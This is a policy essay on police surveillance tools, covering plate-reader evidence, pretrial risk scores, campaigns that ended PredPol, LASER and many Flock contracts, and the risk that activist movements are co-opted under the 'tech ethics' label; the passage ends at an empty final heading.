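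The public safety case for licence plate readers is stronger than it was a year ago. In an article for City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, the criminologists and former police officers Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams describe their 2026 study of 216 police agencies that installed fixed cameras. In the first year, vehicle theft fell by about 11% relative to agencies without them. Other property crime did not fall by a similar amount, which suggests that the cameras caused the drop. Two older trials of readers mounted on patrol cars found no fall in theft.

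Flock Safety had an interest in the result, but the company says in *Independent Study* (2026) that it supplied the installation data and did not pay for the research. Arrests for vehicle theft rose by about 16%, but they began rising before the cameras went live, and the cameras did not increase the share of stolen cars that owners got back. The Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* notes that the study did not examine violent crime. Some thieves may also have moved to towns without cameras, which would make the effect look larger than it was.

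Flock's own research deserves less weight. Police1's *Study validates impact of Flock Safety's LPR technology on crime clearance rates* reports the company's finding that one extra camera per officer is associated with a 9.1% higher clearance rate (the share of crimes that police solve). Flock employees also claimed in a study that the cameras help solve 10% of reported crime in the United States. One of the academics who oversaw that study now questions its methods, according to 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*.

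Critics can misuse figures too. Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes* reports that police cleared 7% of the city's vehicle thefts from late 2020 to mid-2026. But the yearly clearance rate fell to 3.9% during a wave of thefts that exploited a weakness in Kia cars, then recovered to 10.2%. These figures do not show what would have happened without the cameras.

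If the 11% estimate is right, plate readers in a town with 200 car thefts a year would prevent 22 of them. If they record 10,000 vehicles a day, they would also create 3.65 million records a year, or about 166,000 for each theft prevented. Someone who needs a car to get to work might accept that exchange, particularly if police delete the records quickly. Mourtgos and Adams say they did not measure the harm to privacy, and they leave communities to weigh it.

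Those harms are unlikely to fall evenly. *Surveillance Inequality* (Keener, Finn and Baird, 2026) found that mostly Black and high-poverty neighbourhoods in Hampton Roads, Virginia, had a disproportionate share of the area's plate readers. Residents there may have the most to gain if the cameras deter theft, but police also record more of their journeys.

Gunshot detectors have done less well. In a federally funded study of Kansas City and Chicago, the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues found that detectors helped police reach the scene faster and collect more ballistic evidence, but did not reduce shootings or help solve more of them. A faster response could still save a wounded person when nobody calls for help, so these results do not prove that detectors are useless.

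### Jail before trial

Pretrial risk scores raise a different safety question, because their supporters often want to release more people. New Jersey's courts reported that about 27% of the people released in 2017, the first year of the state's bail reform, faced new charges before their cases ended, compared with 24% in 2014. The increase was small, while the jail population fell sharply. The foundation that developed New Jersey's score, set up by the billionaires Laura and John Arnold, provides it for free and has also funded much of the research on it.

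Keeping someone in jail before trial can also harm public safety. The economists Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang studied defendants in Philadelphia and Miami, where chance largely determined which judge set their bail, so similar people had different odds of release. Detention prevented some crime before trial but led to more crime afterwards, perhaps because people lost jobs, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Released defendants were also less likely to be convicted, mainly because fewer of them pleaded guilty.

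The public safety objection to ending risk scores depends on what judges do without them. If they go back to setting cash bail that people can't afford, ending the scores could put more people in jail without making anyone safer. If they release more people, as abolitionists want, the effect on crime could be small.

### What residents want

Opinion polls make it harder to claim to speak for a whole neighbourhood. Hot Air's *Homicide is on the rise again* (2021) cites a Gallup poll in which 81% of Black Americans wanted police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. About a fifth of all Black respondents wanted more police time, and the rest of the 81% wanted no change. Gallup asked the question in the summer of 2020, soon after police killed George Floyd, when support for a smaller police presence might have been unusually high.

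The answers to Gallup's other questions that summer make it hard to read the result as approval of the police. Fewer than one in five Black Americans were very confident that local officers would treat them with courtesy and respect. About 70% supported moving some police funding to social programmes, while 22% supported abolishing police departments. Many people evidently wanted officers to come when called, behave better and receive less funding. Neither abolitionists nor police unions usually propose that combination.

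Opinion on surveillance is less settled. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2022, 46% of American adults thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, 27% thought it would be bad and the rest were unsure. Most did not expect it to change the crime rate. About two-thirds thought police would use it to monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods more often than others.

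National polls cannot show what the residents of Skid Row want, and majority support for cameras does not resolve a complaint from someone police keep stopping. But abolitionists can't treat the people who attend their meetings as representative of the neighbourhood. They can reasonably say that they speak for one position within it and are trying to persuade other residents.

### Small effects and other ways to spend the money

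One reply to the public safety objection is that the benefits of these tools are small or unproven. The evidence supports this for patrol forecasts, gunshot detectors and the early version of Chicago's list. The reply is less convincing for facial recognition, and much less convincing for plate readers' effect on car theft. A better tool or study can also overturn it, as Mourtgos and Adams may have done in 2026.

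Abolitionists can also argue that a useful tool may still be a bad purchase. A council considering cameras should compare them with other uses of the money rather than with doing nothing, and some of those alternatives have good evidence behind them. In Philadelphia, Charles Branas and colleagues randomly chose which of 541 vacant lots to clean up. In the poorest neighbourhoods, gun violence near the restored lots fell by about 29%.

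A larger experiment, READI Chicago, offered men at high risk of gun violence 18 months of paid work along with cognitive behavioural therapy. Researchers randomly assigned 2,456 men to receive the offer or to a comparison group. The programme did not significantly reduce their main measure of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but the researchers could not rule out chance. The results were stronger among men whom local outreach workers had recommended.

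READI also complicates the case against prediction, because it found some of its participants with an algorithm that used police records. The basic idea was the same as Chicago's list, but READI offered people a job instead of sending an officer to visit them. Opponents of prediction could support this approach if they object only to police control over forecasts, but not if they think no government should score people this way.

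Other evidence for alternatives is weaker. In Pew's *Why Are Homicides Declining Across the United States* (2026), the researcher John Roman describes an "amazing correlation" in which violence falls as local governments employ more people. But those employees include police officers, and a correlation cannot identify which jobs matter. The article also credits new violence prevention offices, but these coordinate with police as well as with schools and hospitals, so they are evidence for a broader approach to safety, not specifically for one without police.

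A cost comparison also has to involve money the city could spend on something else. Chicago's $3.8 million came from federal grants for building risk models, so the city could not simply have spent it on clearing lots or creating jobs. The argument is stronger when a council pays for a tool out of its own budget, as many do for plate readers.

### Wrongs that benefits do not cancel

The last reply applies even if the technology works. Police would probably solve more crimes if they could search any home at any time, but few people want to give them that power. An abolitionist can make the same argument about tracking every driver or scanning every face. Da Hora's objection to facial recognition is an example, since it would still hold if the software never made a mistake.

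The argument that surveillance is wrong even if it reduces crime doesn't depend on the results of new studies, but its defenders have to identify the wrong and explain who may consent to it. A resident might accept a camera on her own street and think her neighbours have no right to refuse it on her behalf. The argument also becomes harder to defend as the benefit grows. People who would reject mass tracking if it prevented 22 car thefts may hesitate if it prevented 22 murders.

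Protecting privacy may not require getting rid of licence plate readers. The Reason Foundation thinks police searches of plate records can violate privacy even when officers have honest reasons, but it opposes a ban. It favours a proposed law that would require police to get a warrant before looking up where a car had been more than 24 hours earlier, with exceptions for emergencies and stolen vehicles. A warrant might be enough if the wrong is searching people's past movements without a judge's approval, but not if it is recording everyone in the first place, which only removing the cameras would stop.

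Activists who make this last reply, that a count of crimes cannot decide whether surveillance is just, often also cite studies, such as RAND's, that find a tool failed. The two arguments are compatible. Police who promise a safer city are making a factual claim that anyone may test, and activists can point out that police have failed by their own standard without accepting it as the only one.

A campaign is inconsistent if it quotes a tool's failures and ignores its successes. A group that cites Shreveport should be willing to discuss the fall in car thefts, and should expect the same proof from a jobs programme as from a camera. It should also tell residents whether good results would change its mind. If not, it should explain why it would remove a tool that works and what it would do for the people who lose its protection.

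## What campaigns have ended, and what replaced it

Campaigns have got rid of police tools that failed and also some that the police found useful. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines how this happens through 40 campaigns against algorithms around the world. Fourteen concerned facial recognition or predictive policing, and the rest concerned other uses, from chatbots to exam grades. The cases came from earlier research, three databases of AI incidents, activists and academics. Johnson and colleagues built a timeline of each campaign from news reports, court documents and public records, then looked for recurring kinds of events.

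By the time Johnson and colleagues wrote, owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms. This doesn't mean that 60% of such campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose well-documented cases and counted an algorithm as abandoned if even one of its users had dropped it. The 24 therefore include PredPol, which still had contracts with dozens of cities after others had cancelled.

They divide the process into six phases, which can overlap or repeat: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Pittsburgh went through all of them. In February 2017 its police began testing a crime forecast with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, without telling the public. Residents discovered the test in October 2018, when the researchers published a paper about it. Some of the university's students then made records requests, which showed that nobody had meaningfully consulted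 the neighbourhoods involved. In June 2020, during the George Floyd protests, the students held online teach-ins and gathered 3,600 signatures on a petition. The city replied that the test had ended, so when the council banned predictive policing in September, the ban mainly stopped the police from starting again.

Ending the use of a police algorithm tends to be slow because the people it affects often don't know about it. In 2023, an American eating disorders charity shut down its chatbot two days after an activist posted screenshots of its harmful advice, but people living in an area that an algorithm has marked for patrol have no such output to post. Lawsuits are also slow. Lawyers in Idaho spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to defeat a formula that cut disabled people's care budgets. Explicit bans took much less time, but Johnson and colleagues found that most of the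 24 abandoned algorithms they studied ended because their owners chose to stop, and those owners could choose to start again.

The last phase, death, concerns what an algorithm leaves behind. Most owners did not revisit the decisions they had made with the algorithm's help. A police department could likewise stop using a forecast but keep every arrest record that resulted from it. The vendor can also sell the same product elsewhere, as PredPol did after it lost its best-known customer.

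### Los Angeles

In May 2018 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition published *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, which called on the city to dismantle both of its forecasting programmes, PredPol and LASER. LASER used a points system to pick out "chronic offenders". The original version gave a person five points for a violent crime on their record, five for alleged gang membership, and one for each recent contact with police. Ten stops therefore counted twice as much as a violent crime, and being on the list made further stops more likely.

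That summer, after a public hearing, the city's police commission asked its inspector general to review both programmes, and the department suspended the list. In March 2019, the inspector general reported inconsistent methods of choosing and tracking people, and could not establish that either programme had reduced crime. The police chief, Michel Moore, ended LASER the next month in response but kept PredPol.

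Moore dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing the pandemic's strain on the department's budget and the software's cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The coalition credited its own organising. Its claim is stronger for LASER, because its campaign led to the hearing, which led to the review that Moore acted on. The department had kept PredPol despite the same criticism a year earlier, so the pandemic probably mattered. But the campaign may well have mattered too, since a chief who needs to save money has reason to start with software that residents keep denouncing at meetings.

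The department already had a successor programme, Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing. Under it, commanders still use crime data to choose areas for extra attention, though they also promise to consult residents. The coalition's second major report, *Automating Banishment*, argued in 2021 that the new programme continued the old ones and served property developers by driving poor people out. The police had given up two tools and a list of names, which is a real reduction, but they kept the practice of using past crime data to direct officers.

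PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and stopped calling itself "The Predictive Policing Company". It promised "Data-Driven Community Policing" in its new slogan. SoundThinking took over Geolitica's clients and, according to Johnson and colleagues, bought its intellectual property in 2023.

In July 2026 Los Angeles police also announced that they would not renew their contract with Flock for plate readers, because its terms gave the company ownership of the data. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reports that the decision followed an audit by an inspector general. The audit found that in two months officers had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. The police commission also voted to require public input and its own approval before any new contract for plate readers. In early September the department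 was still negotiating with Flock. Because the police objected only to who controls the data, better terms would satisfy them but would not satisfy the coalition.

### Facial recognition bans and reversals

San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own use of facial recognition in May 2019. Somerville, Massachusetts, followed in June with a vote of 11 to 0. Boston, Oakland and Portland, Oregon, were among the cities that passed bans over the next two years, and Portland's also covered private businesses such as shops. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing as well.

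These laws have three main weaknesses. Most apply only to a city's own employees, so Somerville can't stop a federal immigration agent from scanning someone's face there with Mobile Fortify. They are also hard to enforce against officers who ask a friend in another department to run a search, as police in San Francisco and Austin did. And a later council or legislature can repeal them.

New Orleans partly repealed its ban on facial recognition, and police then evaded the limits that remained. The city banned the technology in December 2020, then in July 2022 let police use it to look for specific suspects in violent crimes. In May 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that officers had gone well beyond this. For about two years they had received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, which compared the faces of passers-by with a watch list. Even many supporters of facial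 recognition oppose this use. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April.

Virginia reversed its policy more openly. In 2022 it replaced its year-old ban with a law that let local police use facial recognition if the software had scored at least 98% accuracy in federal tests. This is a mainstream tech ethics response to a ban because it treats error as the problem. California let its three-year ban on facial recognition in officers' cameras expire at the start of 2023. That ban had ended the use of a San Diego system that held 1.8 million booking photographs and served 30 agencies.

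Most of the city bans survive, and they have probably prevented many searches. An officer who has to ask another department to run a search will do so less often than one with the software on his own computer. Reporters found only a handful of such requests in San Francisco and about a dozen in Austin, though police have little reason to keep good records of them.

### The European ban on predicting crime

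Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned one kind of predictive policing, the use of AI systems to assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use an AI system to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if objective and verifiable facts already link that person to it.

The ban covers software that rates a man as a high risk for committing burglary because of his age, nationality and address. If the score also reflects facts about his past conduct, the police can argue that it no longer rests "solely" on profiling. If the software scores his street instead of him, the ban generally does not apply, according to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines. A European city could therefore buy software very similar to PredPol, while a list like LASER's would raise a difficult legal question about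 what its points measured.

Fair Trials, a criminal justice group, and its allies asked for a complete ban on predictive policing, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for one that included forecasts about places. National governments then negotiated a narrower text. The campaigners saw it as a partial victory with serious gaps, including an exemption for national security. It still bans some predictions about people, however accurate they are, which no American federal law does.

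Police tools outside the ban may still count as "high-risk" under the Act, in which case their makers and users must meet requirements such as testing and human oversight. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay these rules from August 2026 until as late as December 2027, without changing the ban.

A court victory in Germany, which Johnson and colleagues include among their cases, had a similarly limited effect. In 2023 the country's constitutional court ruled against the use of HessenDATA, a data-analysis system built by Palantir, by police in the state of Hesse. But the court objected to the broad powers in the state's law, so Hesse rewrote the law and kept the software.

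### Counting the Flock cancellations

The campaign against licence plate readers has ended more contracts than any earlier campaign against police technology. The digital rights group EFF (2025) counted at least 23 jurisdictions that had ended or rejected Flock programmes that year. In late August 2026, the anti-surveillance group Secure Justice put the total since 2021 at 214 cities and counties. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that 90 of these had cancelled in August, four times as many as in July.

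The latest detailed count is from the Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that is suing two cities over warrantless searches of plate records. Its database listed 284 local governments by 22 October. Lists differ partly because their compilers count different things.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | Flock programmes that places ended, cancelled or rejected | February to December 2025 | At least 23 |
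| Secure Justice | Terminations, suspensions and non-renewals with Flock | 2021 to late August 2026 | 214 |
| Institute for Justice | Cancelled contracts with any plate-reader company, without pauses or changes of supplier | January 2025 to 22 October 2026 | 284 |

The Institute for Justice's definition is the most useful for judging whether a practice has ended. The institute's list includes Newport, Kentucky, and Newburgh, New York, twice each, so the correct total is probably 282 places. Some of them had only a free trial or had not yet installed any cameras. Others, such as Richmond, Virginia, have announced that they will not renew a contract that runs well into 2027.

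Responding to the August figures, Flock said its new city partnerships in 2026 had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one, but it did not say how many new customers it had. Secure Justice counted 165 cancellations in the first eight months of the year, according to TechSpot. If Flock's ratio covered all of them, the company would have signed about 1,650 new partners, equal to a third of the 5,000 communities it said used its products. That would be rapid growth during a national backlash. Flock may instead have left out of its ratio the contracts that towns ended early, which make up most of the Institute for Justice's list.

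Focal News' *Flock Safety cuts 391 jobs* (2026) reported on 3 December that Flock was laying off nearly 30% of its workforce after more than 280 police agencies had cancelled or declined to renew their contracts. Even so, those agencies make up roughly 6% of the more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies that Michigan Public said Flock had contracts with in February.

The effect on police searches could be larger than 6%, because Flock's customers can search one another's cameras. Each town that leaves makes the network less valuable to the rest. When Richmond's mayor announced that the city would not renew its contract, he said the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it.

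### Why towns cancelled

The Institute for Justice briefly explains most cancellations. In many cases it cites only residents' concerns, and officials often had several motives, but the more specific explanations fall into a few groups.

| Main reason | Examples |
|---|---|
| Access by immigration or other federal agents | Woodburn, Oregon; Lynnwood, Washington |
| Misuse by police | Chandler, Arizona; Stow, Massachusetts |
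| Privacy or constitutional rights | Oxford, Ohio; Fort Mitchell, Kentucky |
| Cost or poor results | Killingworth, Connecticut; Salida, Colorado |
| Distrust of Flock | Cambridge, Massachusetts; Bernalillo County, New Mexico |
| State restrictions or loss of state money | Leon County, Florida; Hewitt, Texas |
| Theft or vandalism of the cameras | St. Louis County, Minnesota; King William County, Virginia |

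Much of the campaign's early support came from concern about immigration enforcement. Michigan Public reports that residents of several cities asked their leaders to drop the cameras because they feared local data was helping federal agents find people to deport. Even a town with strict rules could lose control of its records once agencies elsewhere could search them. In Woodburn, an audit found that ICE had gained access.

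Cambridge ended its contract with Flock over what the city called a breach of trust. The city had switched off and removed its 16 cameras in late October 2025. A month later, according to the City of Cambridge (2025), Flock's technicians installed two more without the city's knowledge because nobody had cancelled an old work order. The mistake may have been innocent, but it supported residents' suspicion that the city did not control its own surveillance system.

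San Diego's council voted unanimously on 16 November 2026 to end its Flock contract, after three members who had supported the cameras in 2025 changed their minds. Two did so after learning that police had used the cameras to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. Internal affairs investigators had run the searches, according to an NBC 7 report republished as PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). The department said the investigators had used the cameras in six misconduct inquiries and that its policy allowed this.

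This differed from the stalking cases that had damaged Flock elsewhere. The police were investigating a colleague and believed they had permission. Flock's new rule that officers must tie each search to a case would not have helped, since there was a case. The council objected to what the department considered proper use, and no software can detect that as an abnormal search.

The vote also bears on the dispute over oversight ordinances, which the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition argues mainly legitimise surveillance. Local groups that had organised against San Diego's "smart" streetlights campaigned for the city's ordinance, which requires the council to review each police surveillance technology every year. The council first approved the streetlight cameras under the ordinance, as the coalition would have predicted, but later used the annual review to withdraw permission in a 5–2 vote. At the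 same meeting, it renewed permission for dozens of other police technologies.

Cost is a less stable reason for cancelling. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut". A local government that cancels to save money may sign up again if the price falls or it gets a grant. The security blog breached.company (2026) reports that Guadalupe County, Texas, cancelled because of cost and vandalism, although its sheriff still supported the technology.

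Vandalism appears to have worked in a few places. In St. Louis County, Minnesota, the sheriff decided not to renew the county's Flock contract after thieves took half its cameras. Flock can replace cameras quickly, but a sheriff may tire of asking for replacements. The thieves' motives are unknown, so some of the thefts may not have been acts of resistance.

Republican officials drove much of the late surge. On 28 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas stopped state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. Three days later Florida barred all plate readers from state highways. Governor Ron DeSantis had said he did not want a "digital AI surveillance state", The Record reports. Several Florida sheriffs then gave up their cameras on other roads too. *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that two Arizona cities, one left-leaning and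 one right-leaning, ended their contracts on the same day that week.

Some cities have kept Flock cameras and tried to control their use. Mayors Innovation Project's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (2026) gives the example of Dunwoody, Georgia, which relies on contract negotiation, oversight and transparency. Its mayor, Lynn Deutsch, advises other cities to start by assessing their needs with both police and civilian leaders. An abolitionist would expect that process to end in a purchase, because the police involved are likely to say they need the equipment.

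### How much abolitionists contributed

None of the reasons listed in the Institute for Justice's database is abolition. Caledonia, Wisconsin, and Taos, New Mexico, shifted the money to other police uses, and Jerome County, Idaho, put it towards deputies' salaries. By Critical Resistance's four questions, all three reduced police tools but not police funding, and Jerome County arguably strengthened its force.

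A list of official reasons will understate abolitionists' influence, though. A sheriff who gives in to a campaign is unlikely to say that he now supports abolition; he will say that he listened to the community. Abolitionists may also talk about privacy at a council meeting because they expect it to persuade more people. The trackers also record what officials decided but not who attended the meetings.

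The available evidence suggests that mixed coalitions organised the campaigns. The ACLU says it worked with local coalitions in Santa Cruz and Mountain View, California. In Harrisonburg, Virginia, the council cancelled after members of a local DeFlock group spoke out. These groups want the cameras gone but do not necessarily oppose policing. In Texas, a campaigner told local politicians that they had failed to provide the protections they promised, a complaint that better protections might have answered.

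The timing is also hard to explain by abolitionist organising alone. Abolitionists had been criticising police surveillance for more than a decade when cancellations quadrupled in one month. Reports of misuse, the immigration crackdown and the Republican governors' intervention were much more recent. Earlier organising probably helped towns react quickly, because residents could already find a camera map, audit logs and a neighbour who knew how to request records. But the people who built those resources had varied views on the police.

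Abolitionists seem to have had a stronger role in Los Angeles, where the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition led the fight against LASER, than in most of the Flock cancellations. The Flock campaign succeeded partly because its support was broad, but that breadth also limits what it can ask for next. A libertarian law firm, an immigrant rights group and a Republican sheriff may agree to remove a camera but disagree about how the town should spend the money saved.

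### Ending a vendor or ending a practice

A city can end its contract with Flock and still use license plate readers. Denver's council unanimously rejected an extension of the city's Flock contract in 2025, but the mayor overrode the council. Denver later cancelled the contract and, in March 2026, gave the work to Axon. breached.company reports that the new system has 50 cameras instead of 100, keeps records for 21 days instead of 30, logs every search and has no access to a national database run by the vendor.

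Going from 100 cameras with 30 days of storage to 50 cameras with 21 days cuts the stored data from 3,000 camera-days to 1,050, so the database will hold 65% fewer records if each camera records the same number of vehicles. Losing the national database also removes the main route by which federal agencies reached local records. But police still photograph every car that passes a camera. Axon also stores footage from body cameras and other police evidence, so it may hold more kinds of information about a given person than Flock did.

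Albany, a small city next to Berkeley, California, faced a similar choice but rejected a new camera contract. Its contract with Flock was due to expire on 11 September 2026, and the police proposed a replacement from Motorola with 24 cameras instead of 34. The city had looked for companies that offered public dashboards and had a record of transparency. The police chief said that the department had built its own standards into the contract and that California's rules were among the strictest in the country. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that four council members voted against the proposal on 8 September and one abstained.

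The members who voted no had different objections. Robin López asked his colleagues which of them had "lived in Black and brown skin" or had relatives whom the authorities had tracked over their immigration status. Another agency using Flock had wrongly flagged his car as stolen. John Miki wanted police to have "the right tools" but said residents did not trust the companies that held the data, or others who might get access to it. Miki might vote for a system that the city ran itself with no outside access, but such a system would do less to address the objections of López, who was also concerned about who bears the risks of being watched.

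Albany thus ended the practice without settling on a principle against it. Other places have made a return harder to different degrees.

| What the decision ends | Example | What could bring the cameras back |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | Denver | Nothing has to, since Axon's cameras replace Flock's |
| Plate readers for now | Albany; Tempe, Arizona | A new contract |
| The police's power to buy them alone | El Paso, Texas | A council vote |
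| Plate readers under local law | Sedona, Arizona; Bolivar, Missouri | Repeal of the ban |

In March, Tempe's council approved a free 60-day trial of three Axon cameras as an alternative to Flock's automated licence plate readers (ALPRs). In August, the city switched off all 33 of its Flock readers, and councilman Bobby Nichols said it should "stop looking for other ALPR providers". *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026) notes that the mayor acknowledged the cameras had helped police but thought the potential for abuse was too great.

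Unlike Tempe's, free trials often end with the city paying to keep the cameras. EFF warns that trials let police avoid the normal purchasing process, so by the time the bill arrives, the town is used to the cameras and the council only has to continue an existing service. A campaign that has just removed one company's cameras therefore needs to watch for the next company's offer, which may not appear on a council agenda.

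A local ban does not stop neighbouring governments from using cameras. Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled its contract in August, but other local governments still have cameras within the city limits. The City of Newburgh, New York, dropped Flock, while the neighbouring Town of Newburgh kept it. State law can avoid this problem. New Hampshire requires police to delete a plate record within three minutes unless it matches a vehicle they are looking for, so they can still stop a stolen car but cannot look up where everyone else drove last month.

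## Whether calling these movements "ethics" weakens them

A university course on tech ethics could cover Microsoft's AI principles one week and the campaign against Flock the next. Green warned in 2021 against using one name for such different work, though his warning is easy to overstate.

### What Green wrote

Near the end of *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green lists five alternatives that activists, communities and scholars have developed: refusal, resistance, defence, abolition and "decentering technology". Decentering technology means starting from an injustice, such as housing discrimination, and treating software as only one possible cause.

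For refusal, he cites a 2018 *New York Times* report on technology workers who wanted to know what they were building, Erhardt Graeff's essay *The Responsibility to Not Design*, and the Manifest-No. For resistance, he cites the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project's atlas of displacement in the San Francisco Bay Area. For defence, he cites the *Digital Defense Playbook* and Sarah T. Hamid's interview with *Logic*. For abolition, he cites the same interview and the Algorithmic Ecology. For decentering technology, he cites Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Jędrzej Niklas's 2019 article on discrimination.

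Green accepts that some people may count these movements as tech ethics in a broad sense. But he says they have different aims from mainstream tech ethics, and that the label "risks giving tech ethics the imprimatur of radical, justice-oriented work". In other words, companies and ethics institutes could get credit for commitments they do not share.

In this passage, Green does not claim that the label harms the movements themselves, though he comes closer to saying so earlier in the article, when he describes how companies absorb their critics. One harm can occur without the other. A coalition might keep all its demands while a company boasts of attending the same ethics conference, and a group might soften its demands to win an ethics grant without improving anyone's opinion of the industry.

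### Borrowed credibility

In steps, the claim that mainstream tech ethics gains unearned credit runs as follows:

1. Mainstream tech ethics and these movements have different aims.
2. People who hear both called "tech ethics" will credit the mainstream with some of the movements' commitments.
3. Companies can use that credit to deflect criticism or regulation.
4. People should therefore avoid calling the movements tech ethics.

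The first premise is sound in the clearest cases, such as crime forecasting, where an auditor wants the forecast to work fairly and an abolitionist wants no forecast at all. It is less secure for some of the listed works. The full title of Graeff's essay includes "responsibility" and "professionalism", which are also standard terms in professional ethics, and an engineer who declines a project may be following a professional code.

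The second premise is a prediction about how audiences react. The Partnership on AI makes it plausible, since the companies that founded it could point to human rights groups among its members. When Access Now resigned, it complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the partnership. An activist whom a textbook classifies under tech ethics can't withdraw their name by resigning, as Access Now did, because they never joined anything.

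But people could also react in the opposite way. Someone who learns that people in "tech ethics" want to shut down police databases may start to see a company's list of principles as too cautious. A firm that sells to police departments may not want to be associated with the term. Green describes only a risk and offers no evidence of what readers or voters infer from the label.

Even if people do infer too much from the word "ethics", it is possible to reduce the confusion without dropping the word. For example, a conference organiser could put an abolitionist on an ethics panel and state in the programme that the speaker wants to end the technology under discussion.

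*Technology Ethics in Action*, the journal issue that Green edited, shows how hard the label is to avoid. The issue grew out of Harvard's Ethical Tech Working Group and contains Green's warning, a "call to decomputerize" by Jonnie Penn, and Jenny Korn's argument for a "critical tech ethics" based on critical race and feminist theory. The editorial presents the limits of tech ethics as a reason to widen ethical analysis, not abandon it. Although the articles contain plenty of criticism of the label, anyone who sees only the cover will count Penn's argument as tech ethics.

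### How companies absorb a movement

The claim that the label dilutes the movements needs different premises:

1. Grants, publication and access to officials increasingly go to work that people call tech ethics.
2. To get them, activists and scholars soften their demands, or those with milder demands gain influence over the rest.
3. Officials and the public mistake the milder version for the whole movement.
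4. The movement becomes less likely to win what it originally wanted.

Research on co-optation supports this. An institution co-opts a movement when it adopts the movement's language or people without meeting its demands or sharing decisions with it. The institution often improves its image and may even win the movement's support. Green relies on a 2017 study by King and Busa of a form of co-optation they call "corporatization", in which companies take up a movement's ideas and eventually have a large influence on what it says and does. King and Busa found that big American companies had adopted "diluted and deradicalized" versions of the organic food, recycling and breast cancer movements.

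Companies are attracted to demands they can meet without changing the rest of their business. Many early organic growers wanted small farms and local markets as well as food without synthetic pesticides, but a large company can give up the pesticides and keep its large farms. Similarly, a drinks company can promote recycling while making as many bottles as before.

Roth (2021) describes how the two sides of breast cancer activism held events weeks apart in the same park in 1996. Companies including the biotechnology firm Genentech sponsored the Race for the Cure, where patients and survivors shared stories of successful treatment and early detection. At the Women and Cancer Walk, people in black costumes called for "compassionate use", which lets seriously ill patients take drugs that regulators have not yet approved. Elsewhere, groups of women held die-ins against industries they accused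 of causing cancer.

*Pink Ribbons, Inc.*, a book by Samantha King, describes how breast cancer campaigning shifted towards awareness and screening. According to *The Pink Ribbon Juggernaut*, a summary of the book, activists had concentrated on prevention and environmental causes until marketers realised that breast cancer awareness was good for a company's image. A sponsor can pay for screening much more comfortably than it can campaign against its own chemicals. Publicity can reduce the stigma of a disease and screening can find a tumour early, but the shift disadvantaged the people who wanted to ask why so many women were getting cancer.

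Peter Dauvergne and Genevieve LeBaron argue more broadly that activist groups, including Greenpeace, have become corporatized and that this "weakens grassroots activism", according to UBC's *Not just about the money*. Balsiger (2014) notes that firms often regulate themselves to deflect attention or prevent stricter rules, and sometimes campaign against their opponents.

### Whether this could happen to opponents of police technology

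According to Green, King and Busa identified two conditions that make a movement easy to corporatize. One is heterogeneity, meaning the movement has factions, and those willing to work with companies gain influence through the money they receive. The other is materiality, meaning companies can sell a technological fix that draws attention away from structural change. Green thinks criticism of technology meets both conditions and is especially vulnerable because so much of it targets companies.

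Opponents of police technology do have factions. In Los Angeles, an ACLU lawyer invited the police to comment on a draft surveillance law that the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition opposed. But King and Busa's condition also requires that money strengthen the cooperative faction, and the best evidence of this concerns universities. Green reports that many scholars who write about tech policy and ethics receive funding from Google, Microsoft and other companies, often without disclosing it, and that technology companies also fund the field's main conferences.

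In *Big Tech’s Capitalization of AI Ethics*, Parviainen describes a "virtue economy" in which large companies buy ethics and university labs supply it. In *Voluptuous Disintegration*, Morrison similarly says that elite universities and technology firms have been good at capturing their critics and making them less political. These accounts fit a research lab better than a group of Skid Row residents who read police records themselves, because such a group may need money too but does not need an ethics conference to accept its work.

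Materiality depends on what the activists are asking for. Companies have more to sell than the word "abolition" suggests.

| What activists want | What a company could sell instead |
|---|---|
| Refusal of data collection | A setting that lets customers opt out |
| An end to police searches of drivers' movements | Software that flags unusual searches |
| Community defence against surveillance | A paid privacy app |
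| Fewer people in jail | An ankle monitor |
| Removal of one company's cameras | Another company's cameras |
| Action on poverty or housing without new technology | Very little |

Several of these substitutions have already happened. Flock responded to reports of stalking with an audit tool, courts use ankle monitors as an alternative to jail, and Denver replaced Flock's cameras with Axon's. The materiality condition therefore holds for much of what these movements want. Decentering technology offers the most protection against such substitutions, because a software company has little to sell in response to a campaign for cheaper housing.

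Unlike King and Busa's cases, campaigns over police technology usually pressure a police department or a city council, so a public agency may do the co-opting. When Los Angeles police and PredPol renamed what they did, both used the word "community" rather than "ethics". A movement that rejects the ethics label can therefore still have its other words co-opted.

### What the word covers

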